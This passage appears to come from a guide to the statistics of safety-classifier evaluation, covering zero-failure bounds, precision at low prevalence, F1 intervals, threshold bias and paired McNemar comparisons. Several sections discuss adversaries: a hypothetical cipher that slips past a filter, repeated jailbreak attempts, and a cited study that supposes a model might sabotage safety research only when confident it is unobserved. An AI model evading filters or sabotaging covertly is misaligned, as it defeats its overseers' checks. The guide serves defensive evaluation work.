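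The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in samples of more than 30 patients.

Eypasch and colleagues call 3/n the upper limit of "the 95% confidence interval", which can mislead because the two-sided interval has a higher limit. For 0/100, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0 to 3.6%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) explain in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that the rule is based on the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit and that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. With Bayesian methods, a uniform prior nearly reproduces the rule, but the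 Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of only about 1.9% for 0/100.

The upper bound also depends on the confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) lists an upper bound of 0.8% for 0 failures in 300 at 90% confidence. The same result gives a bound of 1.0% at 95% confidence.

Tuyl and colleagues also warn against treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of failures in a future sample. If the true rate were 3%, a second set of 100 items would contain more than three failures about 35% of the time.

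An upper bound on the failure rate is not an estimate of it. A classifier that misses none of 20 prompts and one that misses 8 of 100 both have an upper bound of about 14%, but an evaluator would not expect them to perform equally well. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) caution in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that conservative upper bounds may backfire when used in later calculations. An evaluator who needs to predict failures or compare costs should use a full Bayesian posterior.

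### How many items a requirement takes

The table gives the smallest number of items needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below each limit, for a given number of permitted failures.

| Requirement | 0 failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% (recall above 85%) | 19 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
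| Below 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 | 386 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

With 120 harmful prompts, an evaluator can show that recall is above 95% only if the classifier misses at most one, and cannot show that it is above 98% even if the classifier misses none. With 180 benign prompts, the evaluator can show a false positive rate below 5% only if there are at most three false positives. With the chat system's 300 responses, the evaluator can show a harm rate below 1% only if none of them is harmful.

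Showing that failures are rarer takes a far larger set. For a rate below 0.1%, it takes 2,995 items without a failure, a figure several recent papers give. One of them, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), warns that treating pages from one bank statement as independent can seriously understate the uncertainty. The same problem arises with prompts written from a shared template.

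The plans in the zero-failure column need the fewest labelled items, but a classifier that meets the requirement by a modest margin will often fail them. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a process with a true failure rate of 0.5% passes the zero-failure test for 1% only about 22% of the time. With 773 items and three permitted failures, it would pass 46% of the time. Both plans would therefore fail such a process more than half the time, though a classifier with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass the larger test 99% of the time.

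The evaluator must fix the number of items and permitted failures in advance. An evaluator might plan for 299 items, find one failure, and then add 174 more items to reach the 473 in the next column. Each plan alone keeps false passes below 5%, but combining them this way lets a classifier with a true failure rate of 1% pass 7.6% of the time. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes the general point that an audit whose stopping point depends on its results needs a sequential procedure, which allows for repeated looks at the data.

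Estimating a rare rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. McGrath and Burke (2023), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, calculate that measuring a rate of about 1% to within 0.4 percentage points takes about 2,500 items with the Wilson interval and 3,300 with Clopper–Pearson.

### Zero counts in recent evaluations

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested whether language models give a firm answer when a necessary fact is missing and they could look it up. One set-up, built on Gemma 4, did this in none of 512 responses, and Bronder reports an exact one-sided upper bound of 0.58%. A second set-up, built on Qwen3-32B, gave 33 unsupported answers. Bronder replayed these with an extra message that contained no useful information, and the model corrected none of them. With only 33 cases, the upper bound on the correction rate is 8.7%. Bronder scored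 each case under two possible values of the missing fact but counted the two results as one observation. Counting them as 66 independent results would have lowered the bound to 4.4% without adding evidence.

Percentages alone do not show this difference in sample size. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) measured how often 18 models offered reassurance instead of practical help, using 130 scenarios designed to provoke this fault. The lowest rate was 0.0%. For 130 responses with no failures, the exact upper bound is 2.3%.

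Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to published safety benchmarks. If a model produced no harmful output on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate would be 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on the full set 59.4% of the time.

Kaur still finds some value in clean results. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to distinguish those two rates. A benchmark of this size can therefore support claims about common harms but provides very little evidence about rare ones. Readers can make such calculations only if they have the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier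 models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

### Why a clean result does not bound an attacker

Like any confidence limit, the upper bound doesn't cover an attacker who searches for prompts that the classifier misses. Suppose a classifier catches every harmful request in plain English but misses every request in a certain cipher. A benchmark with no enciphered prompts could give 0 misses in 299 and an upper bound of 1%, even though an attacker who found the cipher would succeed every time. Adding more plain-English prompts would lower the bound without revealing the weakness. Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking the test prompts to those in deployment, zero failures in testing place no upper bound on the harm rate in deployment.

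Attackers can improve their chances just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Evaluators can test against people or programs that search for weaknesses, but they then have to count each search as one trial. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run one trial. If ten independent searches all fail, the exact upper bound on the success rate of such searches is 26%. Showing a rate below 5% would take 59 searches with no successes, and the result would apply only to attackers with similar skill, time and tools.

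In some evaluations, the model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four AI models would sabotage safety research and found no instances. They caution that a model inclined to sabotage might do it only when highly confident of not being caught, and that they tested a limited set of scenarios. An exact bound calculated from their zero count would apply only to those scenarios, even if they were repeated more often.

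## Precision, F1 and thresholds

Classifier A's precision is 108/117, or 92.3%. Applying the Wilson formula to it is not straightforward, because its denominator changes from sample to sample and its value depends on the benchmark's mix of harmful and benign prompts.

### When a binomial interval for precision is valid

If Classifier A's true recall is 90% and its true false-positive rate is 5%, it would flag between about 108 and 126 prompts in 95% of fresh samples of 120 harmful and 180 benign prompts. A classifier that flags few prompts leaves the evaluator with few items from which to estimate its precision.

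A binomial interval for precision is valid if the evaluator draws prompts at random from the traffic of interest. Each flagged prompt then has the same chance of being harmful, equal to the true precision, and the number of harmful prompts among a given number of flags follows a binomial distribution. If 108 of 117 flagged prompts are harmful, the 95% Wilson interval is 86.0–95.9%.

The benchmark's designers sampled harmful and harmless prompts separately and chose how many of each to include, so the interval describes precision in traffic that is 40% harmful. Few chat services receive anything close to that share of harmful prompts. Medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people have the same problem. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* advises against calculating precision directly from such a study and recommends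 combining the test's error rates with the true prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

### Precision at a realistic share of harmful prompts

Suppose 1% of traffic is harmful and Classifier A screens 100,000 prompts. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts (90%) and 4,950 of the 99,000 benign ones (5%). Of the 5,850 flagged prompts, only 900 are harmful, which is a precision of 15.4%. In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

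precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Precision | 95% interval | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the benchmark) | 92.3% | 86.4–95.8% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 66.7% | 51.3–79.1% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15.4% | 8.8–25.6% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.9–3.3% | 55.5 |

(The intervals come from the logit method described below.)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged prompt is harmful equal the odds that any prompt is harmful, π/(1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, r/f. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violent crime, uses this relationship to work out how well a tool must perform. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99, so a precision of 50% requires a likelihood ratio of at least 99. Classifier A has a likelihood ratio of 18, so with the same recall it would need a false-positive rate of 0.91% or less.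 Showing that at 95% confidence would take about 330 benign prompts with no false positives.

A detector's precision depends on how common positives are in the data, though people still treat it as a fixed property. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector on three pools of data. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% across two pools where most or all items were positive, and was 18.3% in the third, where 10.5% were. The formula for precision based on prevalence, recall and false-positive rate predicted 17.7% for the third pool. That prediction used the third pool's own prevalence and recall, so it mainly tested whether the false-positive rate could be carried over to that pool.

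The ranking of classifiers can also change between datasets. *Bielik Guard* (2026) compared a Polish safety classifier of that name with several others on 3,000 random user prompts. Bielik Guard's precision was 77.7%, compared with 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B. *Baszta* (2026) tested Polish classifiers on two sets that were 43.7% and 100% harmful, where detectors that flag many prompts score well. It concluded that the order of systems doesn't transfer between the two kinds of data. On the 100% harmful set, any classifier that flags anything has 100% precision, because there are no benign prompts to flag. On the 43.7% harmful set, a classifier with Qwen3Guard's reported false-positive rate of 17% and an assumed recall of 90% would have a precision of about 80%.

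A classifier with 15% precision can still be useful. If flagged prompts go to human reviewers, about one in seven of the prompts they read will be harmful, compared with one in a hundred without the classifier. But if the classifier blocks flagged prompts automatically, it will block 5% of benign prompts, which a developer may find unacceptable.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The 15.4% precision depends on a false-positive rate estimated from only 9 false positives, with a Wilson interval of 2.7–9.2%. With recall at 90% and prevalence at 1%, precision is 25.5% at the lower limit of that interval and 9.0% at the upper limit. Varying recall between its own limits (83.3% and 94.2%) moves precision only from 14.4% to 16.0%. When harm is rare, almost all the uncertainty about precision comes from the false-positive rate, which is measured on benign prompts.

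The logit method includes both sources. It works with the natural logarithm of the odds (the logit), because on that scale the formula becomes a sum:

ln(precision odds) = ln(π/(1 − π)) + ln(r) − ln(f)

Recall and the false-positive rate come from separate prompts, so their variances add. For Classifier A the standard error of the log odds is

√(1/108 − 1/120 + 1/9 − 1/180) = 0.326

The first two terms come from recall and make up less than 1% of the variance. At 1% prevalence, the log odds of precision are ln(0.009/0.0495) = −1.705. Taking 1.96 standard errors on either side and converting back to precision gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.8–25.6%.

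*Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease*, a study of 376 children with the disease and 695 without it, used this scale to avoid overly optimistic confidence limits. It counted a diagnostic procedure as reliable over a range of prevalence only if, throughout the range, its predictive values (precision and the equivalent for negative results) were above 95% and their lower confidence limits were above 90%. A safety team that doesn't know its prevalence could set a similar rule.

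Prevalence is often an estimate as well. The simulations in *Analysis of Predictive Values Based on Individual Risk Factors in Multi-Modality Trials* estimate it from a separate study of 100 to 1,000 people. Suppose a developer reads 1,000 random prompts and finds 10 harmful ones. The uncertainty in this estimate adds 1/(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.101 to the variance of the log odds, nearly doubling it, and the interval for precision widens to about 7–31%.

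Posterior simulation is more flexible. The evaluator draws a recall from its Beta(109, 13) posterior and a false-positive rate from its Beta(10, 172) posterior, both based on uniform priors, and calculates precision from the pair. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval, here about 9–25%. Bowyer and colleagues use the same kind of simulation to compare two models.

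The logit and simulation methods agree for Classifier A, but only simulation works when there are no false positives, because the logit method's standard error then includes 1/0. Even with 0 false positives in 180 benign prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 1.65%, so at 1% prevalence and 90% recall, precision could still be as low as 36%.

The choice of confidence interval method seems to matter little. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* compared six methods in simulations and found a bootstrap only slightly better than the rest. In one condition, with 20% prevalence and four controls per case, all six had coverage well below 95%.

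All these intervals assume that recall and the false-positive rate are the same in deployment as on the benchmark. That is doubtful if the benchmark's benign prompts sound dangerous, as XSTest's do. Ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms, so precision would be higher than the formula gives.

### Measuring precision on live traffic

Labelling a random sample of flagged prompts from live traffic avoids this assumption. The published percentages for Bielik Guard fit 66 harmful prompts among 85 flagged, which gives a Wilson interval of 67.7–85.2% for precision. The interval is wide because the classifier flagged only 85 of the 3,000 prompts from real traffic. Annotators also judged each classifier's flags by that classifier's own definition of harm, so the differences in precision between classifiers partly reflect differences in those definitions.

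They read only the flagged prompts, so recall and the number of benign prompts remained unknown. The reported false-positive rate of 0.63% matches 19 false positives divided by all 3,000 prompts. Dividing by all prompts instead of only the benign ones makes little difference when so few are harmful.

Estimating recall also requires labeling a sample of the unflagged prompts. In *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, Webber (2012) studied the equivalent problem in legal document searches. In one example, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3% are relevant. True recall is 1,000/4,000 = 25%. If reviewers read 100 documents from each group, their estimates of recall average 31%. About 5% of the time, they find nothing relevant in the unretrieved group and would report a recall of 100%. Webber recommends computing the confidence interval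 by simulating from posteriors for the number of relevant documents in each group, which gave close to 95% coverage in several scenarios. The same approach would suit a safety filter, since missed harmful prompts are rare in a very large volume of unflagged traffic.

### Intervals for F1

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean. In terms of the confusion matrix, with TP, FP and FN for true positives, false positives and false negatives:

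F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 216/237 = 91.1%

The F1 denominator, 237, counts every true positive twice, so it isn't a number of prompts and F1 isn't a proportion of any set of items. Anglin concludes that the usual binomial intervals don't apply to F1.

Binomial intervals such as Wilson's don't apply directly to F1. *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) instead derives an interval from a related score, F* = TP/(TP + FP + FN), the share of true positives among all items that are harmful or flagged. For Classifier A, F* is 108/129 = 83.7%. Given the total of 129, the number of true positives follows a binomial distribution, so F* has a Wilson interval, 76.4–89.1%. F1 = 2F*/(1 + F*) rises with F*, so converting the two limits gives an interval for F1 of 86.6–94.2%.

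Bowyer and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. A uniform prior adds one to each cell of the confusion matrix, so Classifier A's counts become 109 true positives, 10 false positives, 13 false negatives and 172 true negatives. A computer draws thousands of sets of four probabilities from the resulting posterior and calculates F1 for each. The middle 95% of these F1 values runs from 86.2% to 93.9%.

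Anglin's adjusted bootstrap also adds one imaginary item to each cell before resampling and gives about 86–94%. Without the added items, the percentile bootstrap gives about 87–95%.

The differences are larger in small samples:

- Bowyer and colleagues simulated data sets of 3 to 100 items. The Dirichlet intervals stayed close to their stated coverage, while the bootstrap's coverage was consistently too low. As in their simulations for a single proportion, the true values came from the Bayesian method's own prior.
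- Anglin set prevalence at 10% and tested 30 to 500 items. With 30 to 100 items, the plain bootstrap rarely reached even 90% coverage, and with 100 to 300 it was often still below 95%. The version with added items was almost always at 95% or above.
- Lam and colleagues ran a million simulations for each condition, with prevalence at 50% or 80%. Coverage of the converted Wilson interval was within half a point of 95% throughout, even with 25 items. An interval based on the normal approximation covered the true F1 only 90–93% of the time at that size.

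The converted Wilson interval is the easiest to use, since it needs one formula and no simulation. The Dirichlet method is worth the extra work when an evaluator wants intervals for several scores from the same confusion matrix.

F1 depends on prevalence through precision, which is a bigger problem than the choice of interval. At 1% prevalence, Classifier A's F1 falls from 91% to 26%. The same F1 score can also result from missing harmful prompts or from blocking benign ones. For a safety filter, recall and the false-positive rate, each with its own interval, are more informative.

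### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Many safety classifiers output a score and flag every item above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful prompts and blocks more benign ones, so a fair comparison often fixes the false-positive rate, say at 1%, and reports each classifier's recall at that rate.

With 180 benign prompts, a 1% limit on the false positive rate allows only one false positive (0.6%), because two would be 1.1%. The evaluator therefore sets the threshold at the second-highest benign score. Suppose 84 of the 120 harmful prompts score above it, a recall of 70%. If the evaluator removed the top-scoring benign prompt because it was mislabelled, the threshold would drop to the next benign score. If 93 harmful prompts scored above that, removing one benign prompt would have raised recall by 7.5 points, to 77.5%.

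The true false-positive rate at such a threshold is also very uncertain. Over repeated samples of 180 benign prompts, it lies between 0.1% and 3.1% in 95% of cases and exceeds the 1% target in 46%. A 5% target allows nine false positives and gives a range of 2.7–9.3%, which is narrower relative to the target. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1% could set the threshold at the highest score among 299 benign prompts, the same number the zero-failure test requires.

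An interval for recall at a fixed false-positive rate has to include the uncertainty about the threshold. In a medical example from the paper on *pROC*, a software package for analysing classifiers at every possible threshold, the 95% interval for recall was 26.0–54.0% at a fixed threshold and 32.8–68.8% at a fixed false-positive rate of 10%. The fixed-threshold interval suits a filter whose threshold a developer has already chosen, and the fixed-rate interval suits a comparison of classifiers at the same false-positive rate.

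A bootstrap can produce the second kind of interval by resampling the harmful and benign prompts separately and resetting the threshold each time. But at a 1% target with 180 benign prompts, the threshold jumps between the few highest scores, and the interval is unreliable. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* applies extreme value theory, which models the tail of the score distribution, to targets as strict as 0.5%. The method relies on assumptions about the tail, where a small benchmark has almost no data, so collecting more benign prompts is safer. They are easier to find than harmful ones because most real traffic is benign.

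### Choosing the threshold on the test items

An evaluator may instead try every threshold on the benchmark and report results for the best one. Each threshold's score depends partly on luck, so picking the highest favours thresholds that did well by chance on these prompts. The reported recall then tends to be too high.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, about 10% of whom had major depression, and treated the pool as the whole population. They then drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes, chose the cutoff in each sample that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate, and compared the results with the population's values. Recall was too high by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100, 4.9 in samples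 of 200 and 2.2 in samples of 500. The false-positive rate stayed within one point of the population's value, probably because there were about nine times as many people without depression as with it.

A sample of 200 contains about 20 people with depression, about the same as the number of harmful prompts in the small category used earlier. The bias for all 120 harmful prompts should be smaller, though it also depends on how the scores are distributed. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for this bias, because the formula is meant for a threshold chosen before seeing the data.

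The remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of prompts and measure performance on another. If an evaluator sets aside a third of the benchmark, 40 harmful and 60 benign prompts, then 80 harmful prompts remain for the test. The confidence interval for recall becomes only slightly wider: the Wilson interval is 81.5–94.8% for 72/80, compared with 83.3–94.2% for 108/120. But 60 benign prompts are too few to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate, since a single false positive is 1.7%. The evaluator could instead set the threshold on benign prompts from elsewhere and keep all 300 benchmark prompts for testing. If the developer supplies a default threshold, the evaluator can use that and test on the whole benchmark.

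Even a threshold chosen on data separate from the test items may not suit new data. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) tested seven models that judge images and text. They set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 8,109 training items from one benchmark. On that benchmark's test items, the average rate was 5.4–6.0% for three ways of scoring. On a different benchmark, the same thresholds gave 16.2–17.4%. Two methods that adjusted the scores to be better probability estimates didn't help, with rates of 17.4% and 19.5%.

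The scoring method whose prompt was chosen for the 5% target had a recall of 30.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.9% on the first benchmark, and a recall of 35.6% and a false-positive rate of 16.2% on the second. At 1% prevalence, these rates imply a precision of 5.0% and 2.2%, respectively. A developer who sets a threshold on a benchmark should therefore recheck the false-positive rate on a sample of the traffic the filter will screen.

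## Comparing two classifiers on the same items

Suppose Classifier B, also invented, flags 98 of the 120 harmful prompts (81.7%), ten fewer than Classifier A. Both classifiers labelled the same prompts, so an evaluator can match their results prompt by prompt:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 94 | 14 | 108 |
| A does not flag | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 98 | 22 | 120 |

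Both classifiers catch 94 of the prompts and both miss 8, so those 102 prompts give no reason to prefer either one. The other 18 are discordant pairs, which one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. One classifier catches 14 of these and the other catches 4, which accounts for the entire difference in recall of (14 − 4)/120 = 8.3 percentage points.

### The exact McNemar test

The null hypothesis is that A and B have the same true recall. Each classifier's recall is the probability that both flag a harmful prompt plus the probability that it alone does. The two recalls are therefore equal exactly when "only A" is as likely as "only B", so under the null hypothesis each discordant pair has a 50% chance of being one that only A flagged.

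The exact McNemar test is an exact binomial test on those tosses. With 18 pairs, the probability that B wins 4 or fewer is

(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2^18 = 4,048/262,144 = 0.0154

An equally lopsided result in B's favour would also have counted as a difference, so the evaluator doubles this probability to get a two-sided p-value of 0.031. The mid-p version gives 0.019. Both are below 0.05, so A's recall on this kind of prompt is probably higher than B's.

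The exact and mid-p versions sometimes lead to different conclusions. If the split were 14 to 5, the exact p-value would be 0.064 and the mid-p-value 0.041, so only the mid-p result would be significant at the 5% level. Arawjo recommends the mid-p version for comparing two models on yes-or-no results, as did an earlier review by Fagerland and colleagues. However, its guarantee is weaker. With 19 discordant pairs, two equally good classifiers would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 5 in 6.4% of cases, so the mid-p version's false-positive rate would be slightly above the stated 5%. An evaluator should pick one version before looking at the results.

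Many papers use an older approximation instead. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) subtracts one from the difference between the two discordant counts, squares the result, and divides by the sum of the counts. For A and B this gives (10 − 1)²/18 = 4.5, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.034 under the chi-squared distribution. The approximation is close here, but software computes the exact sum instantly, so evaluators have little reason to approximate.

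The paired table can also compare one system's answers on two versions of each prompt, instead of two classifiers' answers on the same prompt. Kabir and colleagues used the test this way on different written forms of the same 2,049 Bangla prompts. One safety classifier, PolyGuard, let through 32.7% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% of the same prompts in Latin letters.

A test on harmful prompts compares only recall. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) presents a classifier for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text that an AI system reads. It uses McNemar's test to compare an earlier version of Semalith with PromptGuard-2-86M on 16 benchmarks. PromptGuard had higher recall on 14 of them, but it flagged 96% of benign material from AI agents, while Semalith flagged 0.5%. Semalith's own developers reported these figures, but a gap that large would matter in practice.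 An evaluator comparing A with B should therefore run a second McNemar test on the 180 benign prompts, where a discordant pair is a prompt that only one classifier wrongly flags.

### What an unpaired test loses

An evaluator who ignored the pairing might use the standard z-test for two proportions. It pools the results into an overall rate of 206/240, or 85.8%, and calculates the standard error of the difference as if each classifier had labelled its own 120 prompts:

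√(0.858 × 0.142 × (1/120 + 1/120)) = 4.5 percentage points

The observed difference is 1.85 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.064. Fisher's exact test also assumes two separate groups, but it doesn't use a normal approximation. It fixes the total at 206 flags and calculates the probability that dividing them randomly between two groups of 120 would give a split at least as uneven as 108 to 98. That probability is the p-value, 0.095.

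Neither p-value is below 0.05, although the data are the same ones that gave 0.031. The unpaired tests overstate the uncertainty because they ignore that some prompts are hard for both classifiers. B misses 8 of the 12 prompts that A misses (67%) but only 14 of the 108 that A catches (13%). An unusually hard sample of prompts would lower both scores and change the difference less. With the pairing included, the standard error of the difference is

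√(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)²/120) / 120 = 3.5 percentage points

Bowyer and colleagues note that pairing instead increases the variance if two models tend to succeed on opposite items, but two classifiers trained to catch the same harms will rarely do that.

Even for separate groups, Fisher's test also has the weakness that it often rejects the null hypothesis too rarely. Bowyer and colleagues call the intervals derived from it overly conservative, especially in small samples. They cite a 1969 proof by Altham that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which push the first model's success rate towards 100% and the second's towards zero.

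Sometimes a paper gives only totals, so an evaluator can't run a paired test. Totals of 108 catches for A and 98 for B fit many paired tables. If A caught everything B caught, the items caught by only one classifier would split 10 to 0, and the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.002. If the two classifiers had no misses in common, the split would be 22 to 12 and the p-value 0.12. Publishing the result for every item, or at least the four counts in the paired table, removes this ambiguity.

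### Why overlapping intervals mislead

The paired test finds a difference between A and B even though their 95% Wilson confidence intervals overlap (83.3–94.2% for A and 73.8–87.6% for B). Checking whether the intervals overlap, which is how readers often compare two scores, would miss this difference.

The overlap rule is too strict even for separate samples. Suppose two scores have the same standard error, s. Their 95% intervals stay apart only if the scores differ by more than 2 × 1.96 × s = 3.92s. But independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × s. A gap of 3.92s is therefore 2.77 standard errors of the difference, so requiring the intervals to separate sets the p-value threshold at about 0.006 instead of the intended 0.05.

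Pairing widens the gap between checking whether intervals overlap and testing for a difference. With A at 108 flags, B's Wilson interval would lie entirely below A's only if B flagged 91 prompts or fewer. If four discordant pairs still favored B at 91 flags, 21 would favor A, giving a p-value of 0.0009. Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence for or against a difference, although intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of one.

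In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) tested 28 language models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules and counted two models as different only if their Wilson intervals didn't overlap. This rule separated 155 of the 378 pairs of models, and exact McNemar tests separated 154. The counts were close because Epstein corrected the McNemar tests for 378 comparisons, so a pair needed a p-value of roughly 0.0002 or less, and the overlap rule happened to be about as strict. A single comparison between two classifiers needs no such correction, so the overlap rule is too strict there and misses real differences.

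### An interval for the difference

A p-value of 0.031 doesn't show how much better A is. For that the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference itself. The Bonett–Price interval takes one formula and, like the Agresti–Coull interval for a single proportion, adds imaginary items before applying the Wald method. With b prompts that only A flags, c that only B flags and n in total, it adds one item to each discordant count:

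- p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) = 15/122 = 12.3%
- p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2) = 5/122 = 4.1%
- interval = p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/(n + 2))

The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from 1.2 to 15.2 percentage points. It excludes zero, which agrees with the McNemar test, but A's true lead could be trivial or very large. The items that the Bonett–Price method adds matter most when two classifiers agree on every prompt. The plain Wald interval then has zero width, while the Bonett–Price interval is ±2.3 points for 120 prompts.

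Two other methods extend the Wilson interval to differences. Newcombe's method combines the Wilson limits of the two recalls and allows for the correlation between the classifiers' results, which is 0.42 here. It gives an interval of 1.5 to 15.5 points. Tango's method applies Wilson's procedure to the difference itself and gives 1.6 to 15.9 points.

The evaluator can compute a Bayesian interval with the Dirichlet method used for F1. A uniform prior adds one to each count in the paired table, making them 95, 15, 5 and 9, and the interval for "only A" minus "only B" is about 1 to 15 points. The posterior probability that A has the higher recall is 99.0%.

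### Where the simulations disagree

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a different Bayesian method. They assume that each model has a hidden score on every question and answers correctly when that score is above zero. The two models' scores are assumed to be correlated. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weights each combination by how well it fits the observed table, and resamples them according to those weights.

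They tested this on simulated data sets of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies between 0 and 1 and correlations between −1 and 1. The Bayesian intervals had coverage close to the stated level, while the normal approximation and the bootstrap had coverage far below it in small samples. They did not include the Newcombe, Tango or Bonett–Price intervals, so their results show only that the Bayesian method outperforms two weak methods.

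Arawjo ran the missing comparison in simulations with samples of 15 to 100 items. These included very lopsided cases, such as one model winning on 38.4% of items and the other on 0.1%.

| 95% interval for a paired difference | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width | False positives | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 points | 1.2% | 20.4% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27.4 points | 1.6% | 22.9% |
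| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 28.0 points | 2.3% | 25.8% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 points | 2.3% | 24.4% |
| Paired percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 points | 2.3% | 25.6% |

(False positives are intervals that exclude zero when the two models are equally good. Power is the share that exclude zero when they differ.)

Both papers find the bootstrap unsafe in small samples, but they disagree about the best replacement. Arawjo chose Bonett–Price over the Bayesian method because it had better worst-case coverage and a lower rate of false positives. The evidence for that choice is thin. Arawjo ran 300 simulations per condition, so a coverage near 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the gap between the two methods' worst-case coverage (91.7% and 89.0%) could be partly chance. Both methods kept false positives well below 5%, and the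 Bayesian one detected more real differences.

Sample size is a better reason to avoid the method of Bowyer and colleagues here. Arawjo reports that it deteriorates beyond about 125 items. The likely cause is the resampling step, because a larger data set rules out more of the 10,000 draws, leaving fewer for building the interval. The Dirichlet method avoids this problem by sampling directly from the posterior.

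On real models' benchmark results, the choice of method mattered much less. With 100 items, the coverage of all five methods in the table was between 95.5% and 96.8%. Bonett–Price is a sensible default because it needs no simulation and tends to agree with the mid-p McNemar test. For the 14-to-5 split, where the exact p-value was above 0.05 and the mid-p-value was below it, the Bonett–Price interval runs from 0.1 to 14.6 points, which excludes zero and so agrees with the mid-p-value.

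### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose a developer wants to replace A with a cheaper classifier, C. Only A catches six of the harmful prompts and only C catches four others, so C flags 106 of the 120 (88.3%). The exact McNemar p-value for a 6-to-4 split is 0.75.

The 95% Bonett–Price interval for A's advantage over C runs from −3.9 to 7.2 points, so C could be somewhat better than A, or it could miss 7 more harmful prompts in every 100. A developer who reports "no significant difference" and switches from A to C risks that increase in misses.

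A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the replacement, just as a test against a required rate puts it on the classifier. It has four steps:

1. Before running the classifiers, the evaluator fixes a margin, the largest loss of recall that the developer would accept in return for the lower cost. Take 5 percentage points.
2. The null hypothesis is that C's recall is lower than A's by 5 points or more.
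3. The evaluator calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss. With the Bonett–Price formula and 1.645 in place of 1.96, it is 6.3 points.
4. If the bound is below the margin, C passes. Here 6.3 is above 5, so C has not been shown to be good enough.

Tango's method gives a p-value of 0.12, which leads to the same conclusion. Evaluators have to choose the margin before seeing the bound, because otherwise they could pick 6.5 points and declare success.

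The margin should reflect how much harm gets through, not how small a difference the benchmark can detect. A has a recall of 90%, so it misses 10% of harmful prompts. A classifier with recall 5 points lower would miss 15%, which is 50% more. For severe harms, a developer may find even a 2-point margin too large.

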